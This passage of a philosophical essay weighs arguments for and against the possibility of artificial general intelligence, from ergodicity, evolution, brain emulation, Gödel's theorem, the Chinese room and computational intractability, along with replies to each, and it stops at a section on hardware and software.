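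lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left-hand side is the average over time in a single case, and the right-hand side is the average over all possible cases.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the failure of this equation with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so wealth averaged over all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what they started with. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, and over time almost every player loses about 5 per cent a round.

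Suppose a great many players start with $100 each. After a hundred rounds, their average wealth should be about $13,000, but the median player has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average. Anyone who decided whether to play based on the average would probably lose almost all their money.

Machine learning also relies on averages. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, but its users care about its expected error on future cases. Standard theory guarantees that the two will be close if there are enough examples and past and future cases come from the same fixed probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations outside the old distribution. If so, no sample of the past is adequate, and a low training error does not guarantee a low error on future cases.

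Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. The gamble is an example, since two multipliers and a fair coin describe it completely. They recognise this, and reply that the gamble is too simple to generalise from because real complex systems don't have recurrent patterns. Their argument then depends on the absence of patterns, which doesn't follow from non-ergodicity and is much harder to believe. Conversations and traffic are full of patterns, even though they never repeat exactly.

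A learner can even adapt to non-ergodic cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a mint makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time. The process isn't ergodic, because someone who tosses a single coin forever will see 90 or 10 per cent heads, never the 50 per cent average over all coins. But a program that has seen many of these coins can learn to toss a new one a few times and then bet on the side it seems to favour.

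A machine may also succeed without a guarantee that it will. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the benchmark audits can't show AGI to be impossible, but they predict that tests with fresh, unpublished material will show that machines can't cope with sequences missing from their training data. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's unpublished games and the Riemann proof both count against this prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that games and mathematics are logic systems because they have fixed rules, but the prediction would then apply only to open environments such as a household or a business.

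### Whether the model has to be perfect

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university in Buffalo, reviewed the book in detail in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He objects that the book shows at most a practical impossibility with today's mathematics. Turing, by contrast, proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. He showed that such a program would lead to a contradiction, so no future discovery can help. Landgrebe and Smith also claim a mathematical impossibility, but they give no proof of that kind. They argue that no known type of model fits complex systems and that a new type would require a revolution in mathematics. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support their pessimism about such a revolution. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton and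 Leibniz could have been just as pessimistic about calculus. He also quotes a textbook, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves cite, that describes complex systems as algorithmic.

This objection is correct, but showing that AGI is logically possible doesn't by itself show that anyone could ever build it, which is what most people who ask about AGI want to know. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe models that are unobtainable in practice, but still conclude that no machine will *ever* achieve AGI.

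Rapaport's other, more damaging objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model of anything. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith require self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. The book also gives examples of how machines fail in conversation, such as missing a pun or answering a cry for help with a routine question, but people sometimes make the same mistakes. To count as AGI, a machine only has to come within the range of human ability, and people get by with very incomplete models of the world. Rapaport thinks they have to, because anyone who tried to take account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

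The book's argument against approximate models is that their errors grow exponentially. This does happen, and it is why weather forecasts are poor beyond a couple of weeks. It would also prevent anyone from predicting what a particular person will say next month. But a weather model run for three simulated months still produces realistic storms, though on the wrong days. Likewise, an approximate copy of a brain would soon have different thoughts from the original, but they might be equally sensible.

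### Acting without predicting

Near the end of their paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. I think this concession undermines much of their case. Human beings can't predict an open world either. Most people can hold a conversation with a stranger, for example, without knowing how it will go. So a system can act well in an open world without a model that predicts it.

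Simple machines already adjust to unpredictable events. A boat's autopilot can't predict the next gust of wind, but it measures how far the boat has drifted off course, turns the rudder and measures again. A person in conversation does something far more sophisticated, but they also notice when a remark is badly received and try to make up for it.

Landgrebe and Smith would say that a computer, unlike a brain, needs a mathematical model, because an algorithm has to implement one. But the algorithm people write for a learning machine describes how to learn and needn't describe what the machine will encounter. Engineers train language models without equations for English, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe the result as a computable partial model that gets syntax mostly right. They also argue that suitable training data for practical skill could never exist, because such skill operates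 below the level of consciousness. This is a good objection to learning everything from text, but it is less convincing against a robot that practises, since the robot generates its own data about what works.

None of this shows that partial models will become good enough for AGI. That depends on how far learning can go, which ergodicity doesn't settle.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection produced the human brain without any theory of how brains work. The philosopher David Chalmers argues from two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means and that, if evolution could do so, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compares this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before engineers achieved it.

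Evolution shows that matter can be intelligent without a designer who understands intelligence, but not that a computer can be intelligent. Someone who thinks living tissue does something no computer can do can accept that brains evolved and still reject AGI, so the argument also depends on the claim that computers can simulate physical systems.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines what evolution implies about feasibility. Engineers might imitate evolution inside a computer, or they could take encouragement from the fact that a blind process solved the problem and look for a cleverer method. Both ideas assume that intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard to evolve, and the fact that we evolved is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligent beings, the beings on that planet would still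 find that evolution had produced them. This is an observer selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the result.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom use a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up, learn the set-up and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

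Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of all existing observers. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is then a hundred times more likely than heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number exactly cancels this advantage, so the odds are even.

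These two rules give very different answers about evolution. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, since there would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us if it did. If biologists then found evidence favouring the view that intelligence is hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the rule should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it evolves fairly easily. It's reasonable to be suspicious of a rule that can settle a biological question with almost no biological evidence.

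Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that we evolved is not evidence that intelligence evolves easily, so the details of natural history become important. Selection effects explain why intelligence appeared among our own ancestors, but not why anything like it appeared elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses independently evolved memory and the use of tools. Crows did too, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. So it was probably not extremely hard for clever animals to evolve from the first creatures with nervous systems, unless the wormlike ancestor had some rare feature that made it easier. This evidence doesn't cover the origin of neurons, which happened only once, or the evolution of humans from clever animals.

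The timing of evolution provides a little more evidence. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour. In the successful attempts, these hard locks all take about the same time, whether they would normally take ten hours or a million years, and about as much time is left over at the end as was spent on each. The Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left out of roughly five and a half billion. If evolution had required many very improbable steps, the time left over should be shorter than that. Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21 per cent of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours. The same model suggests that at most one hard step has happened in the six million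 years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support. The early history of life may still have involved very lucky steps, but some of them wouldn't matter to engineers, who can run computers on electricity and don't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell.

They are much less hopeful about imitating evolution directly. They estimate that all the animals alive at any time have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution, within a single year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on the detail of the simulation. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and another century of progress at the usual rate wouldn't be enough. They think a good engineer could avoid much of evolution's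 waste, but they don't know whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Developers have since made their progress by training networks instead, which doesn't involve waiting for useful mutations.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain's structure into a computer model detailed enough to behave as the brain does, which would require neither a theory of intelligence nor a search for one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style very well, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, its answer would probably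 be made up. An emulation of that person's brain would have the memory or report that it didn't.

To build a computer model of a brain, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. They then trace every neuron and connection to produce a wiring diagram, called a connectome. Finally, they build the model with this wiring, adjust it to fit some of the recordings and test it on others, ideally with a simulated body attached.

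The table shows how far they have come, mostly according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About ten complete nervous systems | About half of the neurons at once | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | Several whole brains imaged, with tracing and correction under way in 2025 | About 80 per cent of the brain | Eye control and responses to visual motion |
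| Fruit fly | Complete female brain and complete male central nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons, or 1 per cent of the brain | Detailed pieces of cortex, partly with inferred wiring |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny areas in hospital patients | Tests at nearly full scale with greatly simplified biology |

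A map of the male fly's brain briefly attracted public attention in September 2026. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, an article on the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it. Within days of the map's release, programmers had connected simulations of the network to video games. In the version with the shooting game *Doom*, the programmer chose which cells would trigger which commands, so the simulated fly wasn't controlling the game as a fly controls its body. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined several of these demonstrations and writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies." He explains that the fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had been fitted to a single track and made little use of what it saw.

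A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but most current diagrams contain little information about the molecules that determine how strong a connection is or how readily a neuron fires. Nobody can yet reliably work out what a circuit does from its structure alone, and researchers seldom have a wiring diagram and good recordings from the same animal. No one has recorded every pulse from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The usual optical method takes between one and thirty readings a second, which is often too slow to catch individual pulses. Most models also omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that no one knows which of these details an emulation needs.

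The size of the human brain is a further problem. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion to map, and large mammalian neurons are harder to trace. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives, before compression. Better machines could reduce these costs, and a preserved brain can be mapped later. Recording activity in a living brain is harder, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron in the foreseeable future. They would rather learn from small animals how structure determines function, and then apply what they learn to maps of larger brains.

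Emulation offers a way to test Landgrebe and Smith's claim that a brain is beyond modelling. Its supporters are betting that they can model only the cells, the connections and some of the chemistry, and ignore nearly everything else about the 10²⁶ particles. The fly models give them some encouragement, since they predict real responses without describing a single particle. The worm models are less encouraging. They reproduce only a few behaviours, even though the worm has only about 300 neurons and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Missing measurements could explain this, because a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to predict behaviour. If researchers thoroughly measured the connections, chemistry and activity of one worm and its model still didn't behave like a worm, Landgrebe and Smith would have much better evidence for their claim.

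## Arguments that no program can have a human-level mind

Landgrebe and Smith base their argument on how complicated brains and their surroundings are. Other critics start from what programs are and what computation can achieve, so their arguments don't depend on whether anyone can model a brain.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, precise enough for a machine to check each step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statement about whole numbers.

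He constructed such a statement by giving every formula and proof a code number. The claim that a list of formulas proves another formula then becomes a claim about two numbers, which the system can check by calculation, much as it can check whether one number divides another. Gödel used this to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "this system has no proof of G". If the system proved G, the proof would have a code number, and by calculating with that number the system could also prove that a proof of G exists, which is the opposite of G. So a consistent system has no proof of G. That is what G states, so G is true.

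The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded that minds are not machines. There are formulae that the system can't prove, wrote Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, "but which we can see to be true". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer follows fixed rules, so some formal system captures everything it can prove.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, the computer can't prove the system's Gödel sentence.
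3. A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the computer can't.

Programmers could add the Gödel sentence to the computer's axioms, but the enlarged system would have a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas could repeat the argument. In a retrospect, also titled *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas explained that he could have used Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops. He wrote that Turing's result is easier to prove and applies to computers directly, but that he preferred Gödel's because it raises the question of truth as well as the question of what a machine can prove.

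The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if the argument succeeds, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

The doubtful step is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. The computer can prove that conditional statement too, because the reasoning behind it can be encoded in arithmetic. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Lucas's argument therefore works only if people can recognise consistency in a way that computers can't.

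People can plausibly recognise that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, since the axioms are short and look obviously true. But a computer with stronger axioms can prove the same thing, so this doesn't distinguish people from computers in general. The argument needs people to recognise the consistency of a system that captures everything a human-level machine could prove. That system might depend on hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody could inspect it and see that it never leads to a contradiction. Experts have been wrong even about short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of principles that he thought were laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them.

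Lucas left this problem to his opponent, arguing that anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind should say whether it is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that 1 = 2, so it would be a poor model of a mathematician. If the opponent says that the machine is consistent, Lucas can assert its Gödel sentence. But the opponent may not know. A person could be equivalent to a consistent machine even if no one could establish that it is consistent or identify which machine it is. In 1951, Gödel concluded more cautiously from his results that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. He favoured the first possibility but didn't claim to have proved it.

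The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and later concluded, more carefully, that mathematicians don't find truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it yields only truths. They might still use one they could *not* know to be sound. Penrose thought it incredible that natural selection would have given people such an algorithm, but this is easier to believe now that training routinely produces procedures that work well and that nobody can read. Penrose prefers to think that the brain does something no Turing machine can do, and has looked for it in quantum processes in neurons. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that on this view thinking might still be computation, but of a kind that ordinary computers can't perform.

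Human error is another problem for Lucas's argument, because Gödel's theorem applies to consistent systems and people contradict themselves. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are slips, which they correct when they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would accept any statement. That is a fair description of people, but a program can also withdraw a claim when someone points out a contradiction. A language model's fixed rules specify how to multiply and add numbers, and they don't ensure that the sentences it writes follow from any axioms. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent such a program from studying a formal system, judging it to be consistent and writing that its Gödel sentence is true. Both the program and a mathematician could be mistaken about the system's consistency.

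In a 1962 reply to Lucas, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself if he asserted it, but everybody else can see that it is true. It would be odd to infer that everybody else has a more powerful mind. The only reason Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence is that it is about him, and a consistent formal system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence for a similar reason.

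Even if the argument worked, it would deny computers only a narrow ability. Mathematicians rarely need to recognise the Gödel sentence of the system they work in, and nearly all the theorems they prove follow from one fixed set of axioms. Penrose would answer that Gödel sentences are the clearest case of an insight that people use in all their thinking. But he would need separate evidence for that, since Gödel's theorem is only about formal proof.

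### The Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, was willing to suppose that a program could perform as well as a person. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, asked whether it would understand anything. He had in mind programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program can answer that he didn't, even though the story never mentions it, because the program contains general information about restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story. (The term has a different meaning in discussions of Lucas, where it usually concerns what machines can do.)

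Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the sheets contain a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He is doing what Turing had described a computer as doing, the work of a clerk with a rule book. He follows the program perfectly but still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

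Searle's argument depends on a contrast between form and meaning. A program handles symbols by their form alone, whereas a belief or a wish is *about* something, such as a hamburger. Philosophers call this property intentionality. Searle's crucial premise is that handling symbols by their form is never enough to give them meaning. His main evidence for this premise is the Chinese room, but most of his critics reject the premise.

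According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also contains the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

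This answer assumes that a part of a person can't understand something unless the person does. But parts of people do many things that the whole person can't. The visual system uses small differences between the two eyes' images to calculate how far away a cup is, and most people couldn't do that geometry. Searle considers the possibility that he contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He objects that the English one knows the story is about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". That is how things seem to the man following the rules, but the dispute is about whether the subsystem understands more than he does. Searle's answer therefore assumes what it ought to prove, which is his own complaint about the systems reply.

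The thought experiment also relies on intuitions about a scale that is hard to imagine. The language model with 100 billion weights described earlier needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each fragment of a word. Someone doing one operation a second, nonstop, would need more than 6,000 years per fragment. It is doubtful that anyone has reliable intuitions about a man who carries hundreds of billions of numbers in his head and takes millions of years to answer one question. Searle can reply that speed makes no difference in principle, and he may be right.

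Supporters of the robot reply accept that a program shut in a box may lack understanding, and propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbol for a hamburger would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle points out that this already concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and has only more symbols. Supporters of the reply can agree that he has no idea what is going on. They think meaning comes from the connections between the symbols and the world, and that someone can be part of such a connection without knowing it, just as a neuron in the visual system doesn't know that it is responding to a hamburger.

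Searle takes the same position on brain emulation. He imagines a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story, then replaces the program with a set of water pipes. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse, and a man turns the valves according to instructions. Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding. He also compares it to a simulated storm, which gets nothing wet. That comparison works only if understanding is more like getting wet than like addition, because a program that simulates addition really does add.

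Searle denies that running the right program is sufficient for understanding regardless of what it runs on, and so rejects a strong form of substrate independence. He doesn't limit understanding to living brains. He describes people as machines, and says that a different chemistry might also produce understanding, which scientists would have to investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his broader target is functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays the role.

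Searle's argument, even if it is correct, doesn't rule out AGI defined by ability, because he starts by supposing that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also admits that people would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person over a wide range and they knew nothing about how it worked. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the view that computers only simulate thought implies that even their calculation is "as-if calculation". As-if calculation still gives the right total, and a machine with as-if understanding could likewise diagnose an illness correctly, which would count fully under most definitions of AGI.

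Searle's argument is different from the common claim that language models make foolish mistakes because they don't really understand. That claim may be true, but it uses "understand" to mean an ability that shows in behaviour. Tests of behaviour can therefore count for or against it, but they could not count against Searle's argument.

### Writing the rules or learning them

Hubert Dreyfus, another Berkeley philosopher, did argue that programs would perform badly. From the 1960s on, he attacked attempts to build intelligence from hand-written facts and rules. A good driver eases off the accelerator in response to the whole situation, without consulting a rule, and if programmers tried to write down everything that can matter in traffic, they would need more rules to determine when each rule applied. Dreyfus thought that this skill came from having a body, needs and a life among other people,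 and that most of it could never become a list of facts. Decades later, the journal Informatica devoted a special issue, *Mind <> Computer* (1995), to the question "Were Dreyfus and Winograd right?" He was largely right about hand-written rules, which developers have mostly given up as a route to general intelligence. Trained networks avoid this part of his case, because nobody has to write down what they learn. Dreyfus recognised that, but he doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it had a body and concerns like theirs. His doubt remains reasonable for robots and for judgements of what matters to people, but it is a prediction about how well learned systems will perform, and they have handled language much better than it suggested.

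Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, and her colleagues think that learning can't solve the problem either. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), they accept that human thinking is a form of computation and therefore that a suitable program exists. But they claim to prove that nobody could find it by machine learning with realistic resources.

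They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. She has perfect data and may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour looks human. The number n is the length in bits of a situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If ten behaviours out of a thousand would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better.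 Her method can sometimes fail, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For intractable problems, the number typically grows more like 2ⁿ. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second would finish 2⁵⁰ steps in about a second, but would need about 40 million years for 2¹⁰⁰. A computer may therefore solve an intractable problem quickly for small inputs but take impractically long for somewhat larger ones.

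The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of samples, each pairing a string of n bits with a single bit. One of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some short, fast program always predicts the single bit correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to work out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

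Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. She would repeat this several times and keep the best program. If it did clearly better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist. Otherwise, there would almost certainly be none. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so she can't have a fast learning method. The proof also assumes that certain famous problems have no fast solution, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved.

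Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a substantial part of one, such as language or reasoning. They call present systems "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

### What the intractability proof leaves out

The mathematics shows that no fast method can learn from *every* distribution of this kind. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that D begins as the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it becomes any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A learning method could work on human behaviour but fail on the artificial samples of Perfect-vs-Chance. Dr Ingenia then couldn't use it to solve that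 problem, and there would be no contradiction.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no one can feasibly train a computer to label those photographs, yet researchers did so in 2012. The proof would even apply to the trivial task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

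Human behaviour, like photographs, has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A learning method can use such structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet detect the same small features in every part of a picture. A method with this bias does worse on some other kinds of data, but that matters only if someone needs it to learn from those data.

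Van Rooij and colleagues say that their result is a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr Ingenia ideal conditions. They made her task easier in several ways, but they also made it harder by requiring her method to work for every distribution. Unless they can show that human behaviour is at least as hard to learn as the worst of these distributions, their result doesn't set a lower limit for the real task.

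Guerzhoy thinks that a repaired proof would have to find some part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and interesting. People can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour does include the hard cases. For example, people can encrypt messages, and no learner can predict the encrypted text without the key. But another person couldn't predict it either, and we wouldn't consider that person less intelligent for it. The task might become easy if the data included the key and the intermediate steps. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

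The two sides still disagree. Guerzhoy lists a version of his rebuttal as published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original proof. That same year, van Rooij and Olivia Guest published a paper on combining psychology with AI, in which they again describe AI systems as decoys and cite the proof in support.

A true worst-case result can have little relevance to the cases that occur. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is intractable in general, on the same standard assumption, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. In practice, delivery drivers need only a good route. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. That seems too strong, because modern encryption depends on problems that are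 hard in ordinary cases as well as in the worst ones. Van Rooij and colleagues would need evidence that learning to behave like a person is also hard in ordinary cases, more like breaking a code than planning a route.

So far the evidence suggests the opposite. Predicting the next fragment of human writing is the kind of task Dr Ingenia faces, with the text so far as the situation and the next fragment as the behaviour. A model that chose at random among tens of thousands of fragments would almost never be right, and trained models are right far more often. This doesn't make them AGI, but AI-by-Learning only requires doing a little better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the results will collapse as situations become more complex. That is possible, but their theorem doesn't give the length of situation at which this should happen.

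The theorem concerns only how much computation one route to AGI would take. Dr Ingenia sees only samples of behaviour, so the result wouldn't cover someone who copied a brain from scans. It also applies only to programs that act as people do, and a machine could reach human ability by other means. Developers now train models partly by rewarding correct solutions to problems, and a solution can be correct even if no human would have thought of it.

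Guerzhoy has a broader argument against the view that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced people. Either the task was feasible, or something exponentially unlikely happened here and an observer selection effect hides how unlikely it was. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the standard assumption about hard problems than to believe in such luck. His argument doesn't refute the theorem about Dr Ingenia, though, because evolution didn't have to learn from samples of human behaviour.

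Guerzhoy sorted the main arguments against language models and found that surprisingly many are about learning, even when they seem to be about something deeper. For example, LeCun objects that these models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could contain one, so the disagreement is about whether training on a feasible amount of text would produce one. No existing proof settles that, and the answer may depend on the network and the kind of training data.

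## Software and hardware in an AI system

In most arguments about what a program can do, the machine that runs it is treated as a detail. Some researchers think the machine matters more than that, and that chips modelled on the brain might succeed where ordinary computers fail. An exact distinction between what belongs to the program and what belongs to the machine helps in judging this view.

Software is whatever people can copy to another machine unchanged. In an AI system, it includes the network's weights and the code that defines its structure. Hardware is the physical device, which determines how fast the computation runs, how much energy it uses and how much fits in memory. A company can copy a network's weights to a data centre on another continent, and the network will give the same answers there apart from tiny rounding differences, though perhaps faster or at a lower cost.

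Early machines didn't allow software to be separated from hardware. Hooker (2020) writes in *The Hardware Lottery* that, for the people who built them, "the program was the machine". Charles Babbage designed his difference engine only to compute polynomials, and weavers typically threaded a Jacquard loom once because changing the pattern was too expensive. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron machine of 1958, an ancestor of today's neural networks, was built to compute one small kind of network.

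### One neuron, built three ways

Take an artificial neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and with weights of 2 and −1. It computes

y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂).

In other words, it doubles the first input, subtracts the second and replaces a negative result with zero. Inputs of 3 and 4 give an output of 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, so the output is 0.

A programmer could write this neuron as one line of code:

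`y = max(0, w1*x1 + w2*x2)`

To run the line, an ordinary processor fetches the weights and inputs from memory, does two multiplications and an addition, compares the total with zero and stores the result. The programmer can change the neuron by changing only the stored values of w1 and w2.

A single neuron needs too little arithmetic to make good use of a GPU. For a layer of thousands of neurons, the programmer puts all the weights into a table called a matrix, in which this neuron is the row (2, −1). One command then multiplies the whole matrix by the list of inputs, and the GPU works on many rows at the same time. It still has to fetch every weight from memory, which can use far more energy than the arithmetic. The engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that multiplying two numbers took a few trillionths of a joule, while fetching one from a separate memory chip took about a billionth.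 Operators therefore prefer to process many users' requests together, so the GPU can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them.

An engineer could also build a circuit that computes only this neuron. Doubling a binary number moves each digit one place to the left (3 is 11 and 6 is 110), so wires that connect each digit to the next position can do it. Other components subtract x₂ and set a negative result to zero. The circuit never fetches a weight, because the 2 and the −1 exist only in how its parts connect. It is very fast and uses little energy, but a weight of 3 would require a different circuit.

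All three versions compute the same function, but they use very different amounts of resources. Their methods also differ slightly, since the circuit shifts digits where the program multiplies. The neuroscientist David Marr therefore distinguished between the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware it runs on.

### Whether a mind depends on its material

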